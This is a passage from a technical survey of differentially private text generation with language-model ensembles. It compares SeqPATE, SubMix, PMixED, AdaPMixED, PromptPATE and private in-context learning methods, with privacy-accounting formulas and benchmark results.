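$$\eta n\ge\frac{32\sqrt2}{\varepsilon}\,\ln\!\left(\frac{4m}{\delta}\right)\sqrt{\ln\frac2\delta}.$$

With η = 0.4 and the same ε and δ as before, one 200-token passage needs about 2,900 teachers and a thousand passages need about 3,900. The constants are large, so the plain method is better for a single passage. But generating a thousand times as much text takes only about a third more teachers, whereas under worst-case accounting it takes about 32 times as many. Independent votes on open-ended text rarely produce leads that wide.

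Some texts are much more predictable than others. Amin and colleagues use a public model for any token on which it nearly agrees with the private ones, so only the remaining tokens use privacy budget. In highly structured data, such as film records with fixed fields, as few as 20% of tokens used it. *SynBench* (2025), an independent benchmark, tried a method of this kind on specialised text and had to use the private models for about 90% of tokens. The privacy budget ran out before the method had produced enough text to represent the dataset of 5,000 records, and none of the published settings produced coherent text.

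In *PAC-Private Autoregressive Generation* (Mirzadehsarcheshmeh and Khandani, 2026), 128 fine-tuned copies of GPT-2 voted on encyclopedia text and were unanimous at most positions. PATE would probably produce less agreement, since it gives each record to only one model. Here, each record went to half of the models, and a public model had narrowed the choice of tokens before the vote.

Ponomareva and colleagues argue that the privacy loss from generating a text should depend on how much information the private data add, rather than on the number of tokens. Grammar, set phrases and punctuation would then add little to the loss. Tokens that a public model could not have guessed would add much more, and they are also the main reason for using the private data.

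### Losing the variety

Voting can also suppress tokens that should sometimes appear. Suppose all the teachers give three tokens probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10%. A faithful generator would use the second token three times in ten. With 1,000 teachers and σ = 37, the vote counts are about 600, 300 and 100, and the second token wins less than once in a million votes. Adding teachers makes the first token even more certain to win.

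Keeping only the most common answer is an advantage in digit recognition, because there is one right answer and the vote removes errors. In text generation, the teachers have learned a distribution over possible continuations. Cohen and colleagues give the example of an operator who wants synthetic records that represent a sensitive collection. If the most common continuation always wins, rare but valid patterns disappear, and a student trained on the output never sees them. *Submix* (2022), which presents an ensemble method for language models, also describes PATE as more natural for classification because it returns only the noisy winner.

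Votes would split less if each teacher voted for its most probable token instead of drawing one at random. However, this would discard the variety before the vote, and text generated this way tends to repeat itself. Mirzadehsarcheshmeh and Khandani point out that this can mislead researchers, because repetitive text is easy to predict and the models therefore agree more. A method can then have a low measured privacy loss because its output is bad.

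### What privacy requires and what voting adds

Some of these losses are unavoidable under differential privacy. If an operator asks for a patient's identity number, each teacher may vote for a different one, and the system should release none of them. Any token that depends on one or two records has to stay hidden under any aggregation method.

Independent voting also loses tokens that would have been safe to release. If 1,000 teachers each give the word "dizziness" a probability of 1%, it gets about ten votes. A surname also gets ten votes if ten teachers are certain of it and the other 990 give it no chance. The whole ensemble supports "dizziness", so removing one record would hardly affect that support, while the surname may come from a handful of records. Because the vote counts are about the same, noise large enough to hide the surname also hides "dizziness".

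Cohen and colleagues observe that averaging the teachers' distributions has the same defect. Both words have an average probability of 1%, so no later processing of the average can separate them. The information is lost when the teachers draw their tokens independently or when the operator takes the average, before any privacy noise is added. A later section explains how to make the teachers' random draws agree more often without weakening the privacy guarantee.

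The privacy loss for each generated token is specific to private prediction, since generating text from a privately trained model adds none. GNMax adds noise to all 50,000 token counts, but some other mechanisms use the allowance δ to ignore tokens with no votes.

Experiments support the view that voting itself is part of the problem. In *SeqPATE*, Tian, Zhao and colleagues (2022) trained a student to complete sentences with the help of 2,000 teachers at ε = 3. They scored it by BLEU-4, which measures how many short runs of words match the real text. On dialogues about flight bookings, the student scored 3.24 when they averaged the teachers' distributions and 1.85 when the teachers voted. On parliamentary speeches, it scored 0.61 with averaging and 0.47 with voting. Even with averaging, the student remained far below a model trained on the flight dialogues without privacy, which scored 17.16.

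*Private PoEtry* (2026) reports a similar contrast for a different task, text classification, where it gains about 30 percentage points with four private examples by replacing hard votes with limited numerical scores. In tests summarised in the survey *Privacy Issues in Large Language Models* (2023), a version of GNMax for next-token prediction did worse than SubMix.

### Finding something for the teachers to label

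PATE's student learns from public inputs, which are harder to find for text than for images. The input at each step is all the text written so far, so the operator needs realistic beginnings of private documents, and these may be as sensitive as the rest of the documents.

Sometimes part of the text is public. Tian and colleagues give the example of customer service, where the company's questions may be harmless while the customers' replies contain personal details. They used GPT-2 to complete public sentence openings, then queried the teachers for the next word at points in the resulting sentences. No teacher had to generate a whole sentence, and the teachers weren't needed for words the student already predicted well.

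But invented sentences may be poor substitutes for real ones. On the flight dialogues, GPT-2 without further training scored only 0.10, so its continuations had little in common with the real ones. The teachers may use much of the privacy budget on contexts that never occur in the private data. For clinic letters or internal reports, there may be no public openings.

Alternatively, the teachers can generate text from scratch, using the tokens they have already released as context. This requires no public text, and the context is safe to reuse because it is already differentially private. However, every token added to the context must come from a vote or a public model, and one bad token can degrade the rest of the passage.

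### Running the ensemble

Running the ensemble also takes a lot of memory. According to Ponomareva and colleagues, ensembles of trained language models usually need more than 30 models, all loaded at once. A model with 8 billion parameters takes up about 16 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter, so 30 models would need 480 gigabytes and 250 would need 4 terabytes.

The teachers all have to be available at once because each one needs the result of the previous vote before it can continue. With a fixed list of images, the operator can run one teacher on the whole list, save its answers and load the next. Tian and colleagues could do the same because their invented sentences were ready in advance. They ran 2,000 small teachers one after another on a single graphics processor, and the whole procedure took three days.

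Teachers that share one model and differ only in their prompts need much less memory than separate models. But each teacher still predicts every token separately, so a 200-token passage from 250 teachers takes 50,000 predictions. Cohen and colleagues consider this affordable, citing a 2025 price of about one dollar per million tokens, and see the amount of private data as the main limit. At that price, a thousand such passages from 48,000 teachers would cost about $9,600, before counting prompt tokens, but the operator would also need 48,000 separate sets of records, which may be harder to obtain than the money.

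## Can an ensemble of fine-tuned language models generate text privately?

Between 2022 and 2024, researchers built four systems that combine whole next-token distributions instead of taking a vote as PATE does. All four use GPT-2, a small language model that OpenAI released in 2019. The operator fine-tunes several copies, training them a little further on private text, and keeps one copy unchanged as the public model.

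The main measure in these experiments is perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts real text. Lower is better. A model that gave every correct next token a probability of 1 in 20 would have a perplexity of 20. In general, perplexity is e raised to the average of −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next.

### Averaging probabilities

SeqPATE, from Tian and colleagues, is the closest of the four to PATE because it still trains a student. As described earlier, GPT-2 completes public sentence openings, and the student learns from the teachers' predictions at points in these invented sentences. In one example, GPT-2 turns "I want to book" into a request for a flight from Tokyo to Hawaii. At each word of such a sentence, training works as follows:

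1. The student predicts the next word. If the word GPT-2 wrote is among its top five or ten guesses, the operator does not query the teachers.
2. Otherwise, the operator adds up the teachers' probabilities for each word and adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to each total.
3. The operator keeps only the words that the student considers likely, and rescales their totals to sum to 1.
4. The student adjusts its own distribution towards the result. It also keeps learning from the words GPT-2 wrote.

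The first and third steps depend only on the student, so they add no privacy loss. In the second step, Alice's teacher can at worst move all its probability from one word to another, which lowers one total by 1 and raises another by 1, exactly as in a vote. Averaging therefore has the same worst-case privacy loss as voting, and the exact Gaussian formula from the accounting section applies, with μ² = 2A/σ² for A queried words.

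The third step is needed because the vocabulary is so large. Suppose the student queries 1,000 words at ε = 3 and δ = 10⁻⁶. The noise then has a standard deviation of about 69, or 0.035 per word after dividing by 2,000 teachers. Across a vocabulary of 50,000 words, the positive noise adds up to nearly 700 times the teachers' real probability. Across 50 candidates, it adds up to about 0.7 times. In tests on dialogues about flight bookings, perplexity was 7.9 with 50 candidates. It was 18.2 with one candidate, because the student learns almost nothing from the teachers, and 9.2 with 200, because it learns more of the noise.

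At ε = 3, SeqPATE scored 3.24 on BLEU-4 for the flight dialogues, while the best version of DP-SGD scored 1.54. The paper's text gives this gain as 59%, but its table implies 110%. On parliamentary speeches, SeqPATE scored 0.61 and DP-SGD 0.57. For ε above 10, DP-SGD did better, because some of what the teachers learned is always lost in the transfer to the student.

The scores are low in absolute terms. In a flight dialogue, SeqPATE's student model completed "Yes, I would like" with a request to "attend a meeting with the team". Tian and colleagues list this among their good cases because it reveals no personal details.

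### Names that occur many times

A customer's name may appear in dozens of records, so a privacy guarantee for single records protects it poorly. As described earlier for PATE, SeqPATE gives all of a customer's dialogues to the same teacher where possible. The privacy loss for a name then depends on how many teachers are trained on it, not on how often it appears in their data.

Tian and colleagues report in their appendix that, of the 9,131 customers in the flight dialogues, 8,824 had all their data with one teacher, 263 with two, and 44 with three or more. With the noise set so that ε averaged 3 over all customers' names, individual values ranged from 2.85 to 25.6 under SeqPATE and from 0.12 to 732 under ordinary DP-SGD. An average ε does not guarantee that level of protection to any particular person, and even under SeqPATE a few people got very little. But 95% of names were below the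 average under SeqPATE, compared with 53% under DP-SGD.

BLEU-4 at this level was 2.46 for SeqPATE and 0.57 for DP-SGD. When Tian and colleagues also grouped each customer's records into the same training batches, DP-SGD's score rose to 1.45. They measured the rate at which the models wrote customers' names, which was 4.25% for a model trained without privacy protection and 0.20% for SeqPATE.

A model trained without privacy protection scored 8.13 when a simple blacklist deleted names, destinations and some other sensitive phrases from its output. That is about twice SeqPATE's 3.90 at an average ε of 5, but a blacklist removes only the phrases someone thought to include.

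### Diluting the private predictions

SubMix answers each request for a next token directly instead of training a student, and protects the private text by mixing the teachers' predictions with those of the public model. In *Submix*, the operator splits the text into parts, eight in the main experiments, then splits each part in half and trains one copy of GPT-2 on each half. All of a person's text goes into the same half.

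Both halves of a part come from the same source, so the models trained on them should make similar predictions unless one has memorised something. Suppose the prompt is "Alice's phone number is" and only one half contains the number. The model trained on that half puts almost all its probability on the correct next digit, while the other spreads its probability across many digits, so SubMix gives the pair very little weight.

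For pair i, let h_i and h′_i be the two models' distributions and h₀ the public one. SubMix finds the largest weight w between 0 and 1 for which

$$D_\lambda\bigl(w h_i+(1-w)h_0\;\|\;w h'_i+(1-w)h_0\bigr)\le\beta .$$

Here β is the target privacy loss per token, set to ε divided by the planned number of tokens. The operator averages the weights over all pairs and averages the private distributions. The operator then uses the average weight to mix the average distribution with h₀, and samples a token from the result.

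The operator also keeps a separate privacy budget for each part. After calculating the final distribution, it recalculates the distribution without each part in turn, measures the Rényi divergence between the two distributions in both directions, and subtracts the larger value from that part's budget. Once any part uses up its budget, SubMix permanently switches to the public model.

On WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles, public GPT-2 had a perplexity of 37.5, and a model fine-tuned without privacy reached 20.0. SubMix reached 26.9 over 1,024 tokens at ε = 2. That is 61% of the improvement from fine-tuning without privacy, although the figure in the paper's introduction is nearly 75%. At the same nominal ε, noisy voting, noisy averaging and DP-SGD improved little or not at all on the public model.

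In another test, GPT-2 was trained on sentences that each contained a secret number of two to five digits. Without protection, at least 90% of the numbers it generated were real secrets. SubMix prevented this leakage even at ε = 100, where the formal guarantee is meaningless. The mixing rule evidently protects some secrets much better than the formal guarantee implies, but random numbers are an easy case for it because the two halves of a part are unlikely to contain the same number.

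### Why SubMix's guarantee is not standard DP

SubMix satisfies what its inventors call operational privacy, which relaxes the standard definition in two ways.

The first concerns the moment when SubMix switches to the public model. This moment depends on the private data, so it can leak information. A user who notices that the predictions suddenly get worse learns that the recent queries were sensitive for someone. The standard definition of private prediction covers everything about a fixed number of answers, including such a switch, but operational privacy compares only the answers given before the switch.

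*Submix* gives a way to repair this by making the switch at a random time if it has not already happened. For about 1,000 tokens, one version raises ε from 2 to 11.2 and perplexity from 26.9 to at most 27.8.

The second concerns neighbouring datasets. Operational privacy takes one division of the data and compares the output with and without a whole part. The standard definition also covers a change to Alice's text while everyone else's stays in place. The comparison with a missing part does not directly address that change, even though removing many people at once sounds stricter than removing one. A conversion exists for Rényi orders above 2, but it halves the order and at least doubles ε. It does not apply to the main experiments, which used an order of exactly 2.

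The Rényi order also affects what SubMix's ε = 2 means. Even if this were an ordinary Rényi guarantee, converting it at order 2 with δ = 10⁻⁵ would add ln(100,000) = 11.5, for a total of 13.5. With the random switch, the total would be 22.7. SubMix's ε = 2 is therefore not comparable with SeqPATE's ε = 3.

### Sampling as a source of noise

*Differentially Private Next-Token Prediction of Large Language Models* (Flemings, Razaviyayn and Annavaram, 2024) presents PMixED as a system with a standard privacy guarantee. PMixED also mixes private and public predictions, but it limits how far each teacher may move from the public model instead of comparing teachers in pairs.

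Let p₀ be the public distribution and p_i that of teacher i. PMixED forms the mixture

$$\bar p_i(x)=w_i\,p_i(x)+(1-w_i)\,p_0(x)$$

with the largest weight w_i that keeps it within a set distance of p₀. It averages the mixtures and samples one token from the average. It adds no noise to any probability.

The simplest version of the proof, which an appendix covers, measures distance by the largest ratio. Suppose every mixture stays within a factor e^r of the public model, so that for every token x

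$$e^{-r}p_0(x)\le \bar p_i(x)\le e^{r}p_0(x).$$

Let p be the average over n teachers and p₋ᵢ the average without Alice's teacher. The weight of each remaining teacher depends only on that teacher and the public model, so it stays the same. Then

$$\frac{p(x)}{p_{-i}(x)}=\frac{n-1}{n}+\frac1n\cdot\frac{\bar p_i(x)}{p_{-i}(x)}\le 1+\frac{e^{2r}-1}{n}.$$

The inequality holds because Alice's teacher gives x at most e^r times its public probability and the other teachers give it at least e^{−r} times. The same bound holds in the other direction, and also if Alice's teacher stays but changes its prediction. Each token therefore satisfies DP with δ = 0 and

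$$\varepsilon_{\text{token}}=\ln\left(1+\frac{e^{2r}-1}{n}\right).$$

The random draw protects privacy here, as Laplace or Gaussian noise does in PATE. An observer sees one token, and every token is almost as likely without Alice's teacher as with it. If the operator published the averaged probabilities instead, anyone who knew the other teachers' predictions could calculate her teacher's exactly.

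The guarantee covers only sampling from the full distribution. Operators often cut off unlikely tokens or lower the temperature to make text more coherent, and both can increase the privacy loss. The private output is the sampled token, and temperature changes the distribution before that token is drawn, so *Submix* is wrong to describe temperature as post-processing. A temperature of 0.5, for example, squares the ratio between two tokens' probabilities.

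### A gap in the proof

The experiments measure distance by Rényi divergence of order 3, which allows larger differences on rare tokens. The main proof has to show that Alice's teacher is close to the other teachers if all of them are close to the public model. The proof uses a rule that is valid when the limits on distance hold at every order, but PMixED enforces them at only one order.

Suppose the public model gives a surname a probability of one in a million, Alice's teacher gives it 46 in a million and the other teachers give it 0.0032 in a million, while all the models nearly agree on other words. At order 3, each teacher's divergence from the public model is within 0.05. By the rule, the divergence between Alice's teacher and the others should be within 0.2, but it is actually 4.6.

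Averaging over 80 teachers reduces the privacy loss for this token to about 0.009, which is still three times what the budget in the main experiment would allow per token if all the teachers took part. The published guarantee can therefore fail for rare words, including many names. Limiting the ratio for every token, as in the simpler proof, would prevent this failure, but the teachers would have to stay closer to the public model.

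### One budget for many tokens

An operator who wants to release T tokens at a total of ε can spend only ε/T on each. Solving the formula above for r gives

$$r=\tfrac12\ln\bigl(1+n(e^{\varepsilon/T}-1)\bigr)\approx\frac{n\varepsilon}{2T}$$

when T is large. As T grows, r goes to zero and every mixture turns into the public model.

Suppose the public model gives "dizziness" a probability of 10% and each of the 80 teachers gives it 50%. The table shows the probability after mixing at ε = 8, under the simple limit on ratios and under PMixED's limit at order 3 with δ = 10⁻⁵.

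| Tokens to release | Limit on ratios | Limit at order 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 12.8% | 15.3% |
| 8,192 | 10.4% | 12.1% |
| 100,000 | 10.03% | 10.6% |

Although the teachers agree completely here, PMixED still dilutes their predictions, because its weights depend only on the distance from the public model. SubMix would not dilute such predictions, because its pairs of models agree.

PMixED recovers some of this by sampling teachers at random. Each of the 80 teachers contributes to a given token with a probability of 3%, so 2.4 teachers contribute on average, and about 9% of tokens come from the public model alone. Like the sampling of records described at the start, this lowers the privacy loss and allows larger weights, but the weights still shrink as T grows.

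In the main test, PMixED lowered perplexity on WikiText-103 from 38.63 to 31.95 at ε = 8 over 1,024 tokens. Fine-tuning without privacy reached 25.11. Extending the budget to 8,192 tokens raised perplexity by 1.6 points. When Flemings and colleagues lowered ε to between 2 and 4, PMixED did little better than the public model. At order 3, converting to ordinary DP already adds 4.8 to ε, so a smaller total requires a higher order, which forces the teachers closer to the public model.

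PMixED beat DP-SGD by one point on WikiText-103 and by three on One Billion Word, a collection of news text. The comparison is unfair to PMixED in one respect, because its guarantee is meant to cover a whole teacher's data, about 11,500 training sequences, while DP-SGD's covers a single sequence. But the DP-SGD model used batches of 256 sequences, whereas the SubMix researchers, following newer advice, had tried 2,048 to 8,192. A better-tuned DP-SGD model might well have erased the one-point lead.

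### Measuring the loss for each token

PMixED assigns the same privacy loss to every token, even where the teachers and the public model agree. *Adaptively Private Next-Token Prediction of Large Language Models* (Flemings, Razaviyayn and Annavaram, 2024) describes a sequel, AdaPMixED, that calculates the actual loss instead. For each token, it removes each teacher in turn, measures how much the final distribution changes, and records the largest Rényi divergence. This data-dependent accounting is much easier than for a noisy vote because the operator knows both distributions exactly. AdaPMixED also avoids the faulty step in PMixED's proof.

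AdaPMixED adds a screening test for tokens on which the private and public models disagree strongly. The operator mixes a tiny share of the private predictions into the public distribution, adds Gaussian noise to the probabilities of the 60 most likely tokens, and measures the result's distance from the public distribution. If the distance is above a threshold, the operator uses only the public model for that token.

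The table shows what each change contributed over 9,728 tokens of WikiText-103.

| Version | ε | Perplexity | Tokens left to the public model |
|---|---|---|---|
| PMixED | 4.40 | 38.07 | 0 |
| PMixED with screening | 4.14 | 38.15 | 716 |
| Data-dependent accounting only | 0.96 | 31.42 | 0 |
| Both (AdaPMixED) | 0.92 | 31.75 | 1,026 |

Nearly all the improvement comes from the data-dependent accounting, which lowers ε by a factor of 4.6. Perplexity also improves because the versions with this accounting let the teachers move much further from the public model.

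The screening seems to do very little. In the main experiments, the private share was 0.0001, so the teachers could change any probability by at most that much, while the noise had a standard deviation of 0.01. The result of the test therefore depends mostly on the noise. This would explain why screening saved no more privacy loss than skipping tokens at random. It skipped 10.5% of the tokens and saved about 7% of the privacy loss before conversion.

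Flemings and colleagues report that AdaPMixED reduces the privacy loss over 1,024 tokens by a factor of 16, from ε = 8 to about 0.5, and improves perplexity by 1.4 points. Conversion from Rényi DP accounts for 0.45 of that 0.5. Over 99,840 tokens, or about 500 passages of 200 tokens, ε was 5.25 on WikiText-103 and 3.19 on One Billion Word, and perplexity was about 2.5 and 5 points better, respectively, than with DP-SGD at ε = 8. The original PMixED did no better than the public model at that length.

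Like PATE's data-dependent figures, these values of ε apply only to the datasets and queries used to measure them. With AdaPMixED's settings for WikiText-103, PMixED's worst-case formula gives a privacy loss of about 14 for a single token at order 18, while the measured average was 0.00005. Encyclopedia articles rarely make one teacher differ sharply from the other 99, but an attacker would choose prompts that do.

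As with PATE, publishing these values or stopping when they reach a set limit would leak information. Flemings and colleagues suggest smooth sensitivity as a remedy but do not apply it. Comparing 5.25 with DP-SGD's 8 is misleading because the 8 holds for any data and any number of queries.

### How much did the private data add?

A private system that copied the public model would have perfect privacy and a reasonable perplexity, so the public model is the useful baseline. The last column shows how much each system achieved of the improvement available from the private data.

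| System and text | Public model | Private system | Without privacy | Share achieved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SeqPATE, flight dialogues | 19.4 | 8.0 | 3.9 | 73% |
| SeqPATE, parliamentary speeches | 45.4 | 33.9 | 23.3 | 52% |
| SubMix, Wikipedia | 37.5 | 26.9 | 20.0 | 61% |
| PMixED, Wikipedia | 38.6 | 32.0 | 25.1 | 49% |

The guarantees differ too much to rank the rows against each other, but the private text produced a substantial gain in each case.

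About four fifths of SeqPATE's total improvement on the flight dialogues came before any teacher was involved. Training ordinary GPT-2 on its own completions of public sentence openings reduced its perplexity from 63.2 to 19.4. The openings were the first four tokens of real sentences from the same dataset, so training on them taught the student what flight dialogues look like. Few operators with sensitive text will have public openings that fit so well. When neither method trained on GPT-2's completions, SeqPATE's perplexity was 16.1, worse than DP-SGD's 12.1.

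The results differ on BLEU-4, because it scores the text a model writes. On the flight dialogues, the public steps raised it only from 0.10 to 0.25, and the teachers raised it to 3.24. Nearly all of that gain came from private data, but the gain was only 18% of what training without privacy achieved. The public model can supply general fluency, but matching the wording of real dialogues takes private data. Most of that wording was lost through the noise and the training of a student.

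There is no such check for the three mixing systems. Their main tests gave the models real text and scored the probability of each next token. When a system writes a whole passage, its mistakes can build up, and *Submix* acknowledges that sampling from the full distribution tends to produce incoherent text. These experiments show that an ensemble can predict private text better than a public model can, but not that it can write good passages.

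The gains also depend on how well the public model already predicts the text. GPT-2 has plenty of room to improve on Wikipedia text, and a current model would have less. The perplexities would be very different today, so such results are most useful as evidence about the methods.

### Later attempts

*Optimal Domain-Aware Privacy Mechanisms for Synthetic Data Generation* (2026) tries to improve the mixing step. It points out that SubMix and PMixED use the public distribution mainly as a source of noise and adjust only how much of it to add, and it proposes PubMix as a possible replacement. With PubMix, an operator would still need a way to add up the privacy loss over a whole text. Mirzadehsarcheshmeh and Khandani compare PMixED with a system that offers a different kind of guarantee, which a later section describes.

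Other researchers have dropped fine-tuning. *Privacy Preserving In-Context-Learning Framework for Large Language Models* (2025) puts the private records into prompts and blends the resulting tokens with tokens from a public model. The operator no longer has to train any teachers, but every generated token still adds to the privacy loss, and the researchers expect worse results than from private fine-tuning.

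## Can prompts take the place of trained teachers?

A language model can learn a task from a few worked examples in its prompt, with no change to its parameters. Researchers call this in-context learning. To classify film reviews as positive or negative, for example, an operator gives the model an instruction, one labeled review of each kind, and then the new review. The model continues the text with a label.

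A single model can serve as the whole ensemble, because the operator can put different private examples in each prompt and count each prompt as a teacher. A prompt takes up less than a kilobyte, while a fine-tuned copy of even a small model takes up hundreds of megabytes. Each teacher also needs very little data, since four patient records are enough for a prompt but too few to train a model.

The examples in the prompt still need protection. In *Flocks of Stochastic Parrots*, Duan, Dziedzic and colleagues (2023) tested whether an attacker could tell if a text was in the prompt of GPT-3 Babbage, a small version of OpenAI's GPT-3. The prompt held one private example. The attack works because the model gives an unusually high probability to the correct label of a text in its prompt. Given one text from the prompt and one from outside it, the attack ranked the text from the prompt higher 84%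 of the time on average.

### Voting on labels

PromptPATE, which Duan and colleagues proposed as a defence, follows PATE closely. In the main experiments, each of the 200 teachers is a prompt containing one private example. The teachers vote on labels for up to 500 public texts using Confident-GNMax, which withholds a label when they seem to disagree. The operator then searches the newly labelled texts for the one that works best as the only example in a new prompt, testing each candidate on the other texts. The best prompt becomes the student. It contains no private text, so the operator can publish it and use it any number of times.

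The table shows the student's accuracy on four tasks when the public and private texts came from the same source (δ = 10⁻⁶). The last column is for the best private example that Duan and colleagues found.

| Task | No examples | PromptPATE | ε | Without privacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews (SST-2) | 76.3% | 88.8% | 0.178 | 93.8% |
| News topics (AG News) | 62.0% | 71.7% | 0.248 | 78.2% |
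| Question types (TREC) | 40.7% | 52.8% | 0.281 | 58.7% |
| Encyclopedia topics (DBpedia) | 44.2% | 80.3% | 0.194 | 85.6% |

The public texts do not have to match the private ones. With news articles as the public texts for DBpedia, accuracy was 74.6%, at nearly the same ε. (The abstract's headline result, 92.7% on film reviews at ε = 0.147 with a larger model, combines two experiments. The results table gives 92.3% at 0.147 and 92.7% at 0.154.)

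These values of ε are far below those of the original PATE students for two reasons. First, a prompt needs few labels. In a test on DBpedia, accuracy stopped improving after about 100 queries. Second, the teachers usually agree, and Duan and colleagues think this may be because they all share one model. The ε values depend on that agreement, so the earlier warnings about data-dependent accounting apply. Teachers that share a model can also all make the same mistake, which a vote cannot correct. The audit described earlier also found that a single malicious example can completely control a PromptPATE teacher.

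Wu, Panda and colleagues (2023), in *Privacy-Preserving In-Context Learning for Large Language Models*, have the teachers vote on every user's question instead of training a student. They draw a fresh random sample of the private examples for each question. Without this sampling, the votes would normally exhaust the privacy budget quickly. In their tests, ten teachers with four examples each used about 40 of up to 8,000 examples, or 0.5%. At that rate, if a vote has a privacy loss of ε = 1 for the sampled records, its loss for the whole dataset is about 0.0086 by the sampling formula given earlier. By advanced composition, 10,000 such votes have a total loss of about 4.8 (δ = 0.00001).

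They set their budgets for 10,000 questions. On AG News, accuracy was 75.5% at ε = 1 and 81.0% at ε = 3, compared with 52.6% with no examples. An ordinary prompt with four private examples averaged only 68.8%, because its accuracy varied a lot with the choice of examples, which voting evens out. But on TREC and Amazon product reviews, even examples without privacy protection barely improved on an empty prompt, so a private method had little gain to preserve.

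### Combining whole replies

A plain vote is unsuitable for longer answers because two teachers are unlikely to write the same one. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are 50,000¹⁰⁰ possible replies of 100 tokens. Voting token by token would add to the privacy loss at each of the 100 tokens. Wu and colleagues instead let every teacher write a complete reply and then combine the replies in a simpler form.

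Their first method uses an embedding model to turn each reply into a vector of length 1 that represents its meaning. The operator averages the vectors and adds Gaussian noise. The average isn't text, so the language model also writes 100 candidate replies without seeing any private examples, and the operator releases the candidate whose embedding is closest to the noisy average. Only the average uses the private data, so the privacy loss doesn't depend on the length of the reply.

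The second method counts how many replies contain each word and releases the most common words as keywords. The model then writes a new reply from the question and the keywords, which is post-processing. Choosing K keywords one at a time would add up K privacy losses, so Wu and colleagues choose them all at once, in one of two ways:

- When the list of possible words is not too long, the joint exponential mechanism picks a whole ranked sequence of K words at random, strongly favouring sequences with high counts.
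- When the list is very long, the operator tests whether the Kth word leads the next one by more than 2. Changing one reply can lower one count by 1 and raise another by 1, so with a lead that large, the same K words would win on any neighbouring dataset. The operator can then release them without noise. The test itself has to be noisy, and if it fails, the model answers without keywords.

Wu and colleagues compared the methods on questions about scanned documents, using 100 teachers and a budget for 100 questions. The scores below are ROUGE-1, which measures how many words a reply shares with the correct answer.

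| Method | ε = 1 | Same method without noise |
|---|---|---|
| No private examples | 19.1 | 19.1 |
| Embeddings | 37.8 | 38.0 |
| Keywords | 59.9 | 62.4 |
| One private example in an ordinary prompt | – | 50.7 |

The noise does almost no harm to the embedding method. Wu and colleagues say its scores are low mainly because turning replies into embeddings loses information and because the model wrote few good candidates without the private examples. Even a perfect average cannot supply the right answer if none of the candidates contains it. *Public Data Assisted Differentially Private In-Context Learning* (2025) describes a related method that groups private and public answers into clusters and passes on the public answer nearest to each cluster's centre, so it has a similar limit.

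Keywords did better than an ordinary prompt here because the answers were short and many teachers produced the same words. But keywords don't preserve word order or the links between words. From "fever", "cough" and "no", for example, a model cannot determine which symptom the patient lacked. On summaries of chat conversations, which are longer, the best keyword method scored 40.0 at ε = 1, about 59% of the way from a prompt with no examples (35.3) to an ordinary prompt with four examples (43.3).

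### Writing examples token by token

Tang, Shin and colleagues (2023), in *Privacy-Preserving In-Context Learning with Differentially Private Few-Shot Generation*, use the teachers to write synthetic examples, which then go into a prompt in place of private ones. After that, the operator can answer any number of questions without further privacy loss, and needs no public texts. To write an example about a school, for instance, the operator repeats these steps for every token:

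1. Draw a fresh random sample of private texts about schools, and divide it among the teachers.
2. Have each teacher compute a next-token distribution for a similar text, given the tokens released so far.
3. Give the model the same instruction with no private texts, and keep only its 100 most likely tokens as candidates.
4. Average the teachers' probabilities for those candidates, add Gaussian noise, and release the token with the highest result.

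The candidate list matters most when there are few teachers. In a test on film descriptions with ten teachers at ε = 4, the finished prompt produced the right director 70.8% of the time with the list and 9.2% without it. With 80 teachers, the list was not needed.

Drawing fresh samples for each token keeps the noise low enough for the method to work. For DBpedia, 40 teachers with two texts each used 80 of the 40,000 texts on a topic. At ε = 1, the noise in each averaged probability had a standard deviation of about 0.02. If the teachers kept the same texts for all 100 tokens, the exact Gaussian formula would require more than 50 times as much noise, which would be larger than any probability. Sampling helps less with small datasets. The smallest TREC class has only 835 questions, so 80 of them are nearly 10% of the class, and TREC needed twice the noise level of DBpedia even though its examples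 were at most 15 tokens long.

This table shows the accuracy of GPT-3 Babbage with four examples of each kind. For the third column, the model generated the examples from the instruction alone.

| Task | No examples | Invented | Private, ε = 1 | Without privacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG News | 47.9% | 68.0% | 64.1% | 69.3% |
| DBpedia | 30.4% | 60.4% | 81.2% | 82.3% |
| TREC | 35.4% | 45.7% | 50.7% | 50.6% |
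| Film genres | 17.2% | 40.1% | 46.3% | 54.4% |
| Film directors | 47.9% | 67.2% | 69.2% | 80.1% |

The invented examples are a much tougher baseline than an empty prompt. They account for all the improvement on AG News and most of it on the two film tasks. Only DBpedia shows a large gain from private data, and that gain disappeared with GPT-3 Davinci, a larger model, which reached 90.4% with examples it invented and 87.2% with private ones at ε = 4. Some of PromptPATE's gain over an empty prompt may likewise come from showing the model the form of the task. Today's models are far stronger than Davinci, so public benchmarks like these are probably a poor guide to how much private examples would help now.

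The guarantee is also weaker than a typical guarantee with ε = 1, because Tang and colleagues set δ to one over the number of records, and the usual advice is to set it well below that. On AG News, making δ ten times smaller raises ε from 1 to 1.9.

Amin and colleagues note that such methods had produced fewer than ten examples at reasonable privacy levels, although one of Tang and colleagues' tests used twelve. A hundred examples of 100 tokens would require 10,000 releases. Drawing fresh samples for each token also rules out a standard shortcut, in which a language model stores its work on the prompt and reuses it for the next token. With 40 teachers, the model must therefore process 4,000 prompts from the beginning to generate one 100-token example. Tang and colleagues call this redrawing their method's main weakness, and expect private fine-tuning to work better for large amounts of text.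 Amin and colleagues avoided redrawing and generated thousands of examples, as the next section describes.

### Writing one instruction

In the methods described so far, the model that reads the private examples may belong to an outside company. Differential privacy limits what the released answers reveal, but the company still receives every record. *DP-OPT* (Hong, Wang and colleagues, 2023) keeps the records on the operator's own computers. A small local model writes an instruction for the task, and only the finished instruction goes to the commercial model. One instruction written without privacy protection contained three training sentences almost word for word.

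In DP-OPT, the teachers vote on each token of the instruction. The selection rule considers only the ten tokens with the most votes, which avoids adding noise to tens of thousands of zero counts. Part of the δ allowance covers the risk that one record changes which tokens are in the top ten. If no token has a clear enough lead, the rule returns nothing, and the operator tries again with a new sample. If that also fails, the instruction ends there.

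At ε = 8, the instructions raised a GPT-3.5 model's average accuracy on four tasks from 76.3% to 81.4%. Over 80% of that gain came from TREC, and accuracy on film reviews did not improve. When the privacy budget is small, the rule often blocks new tokens, and the model uses the instruction it started with.

### Answering from private documents

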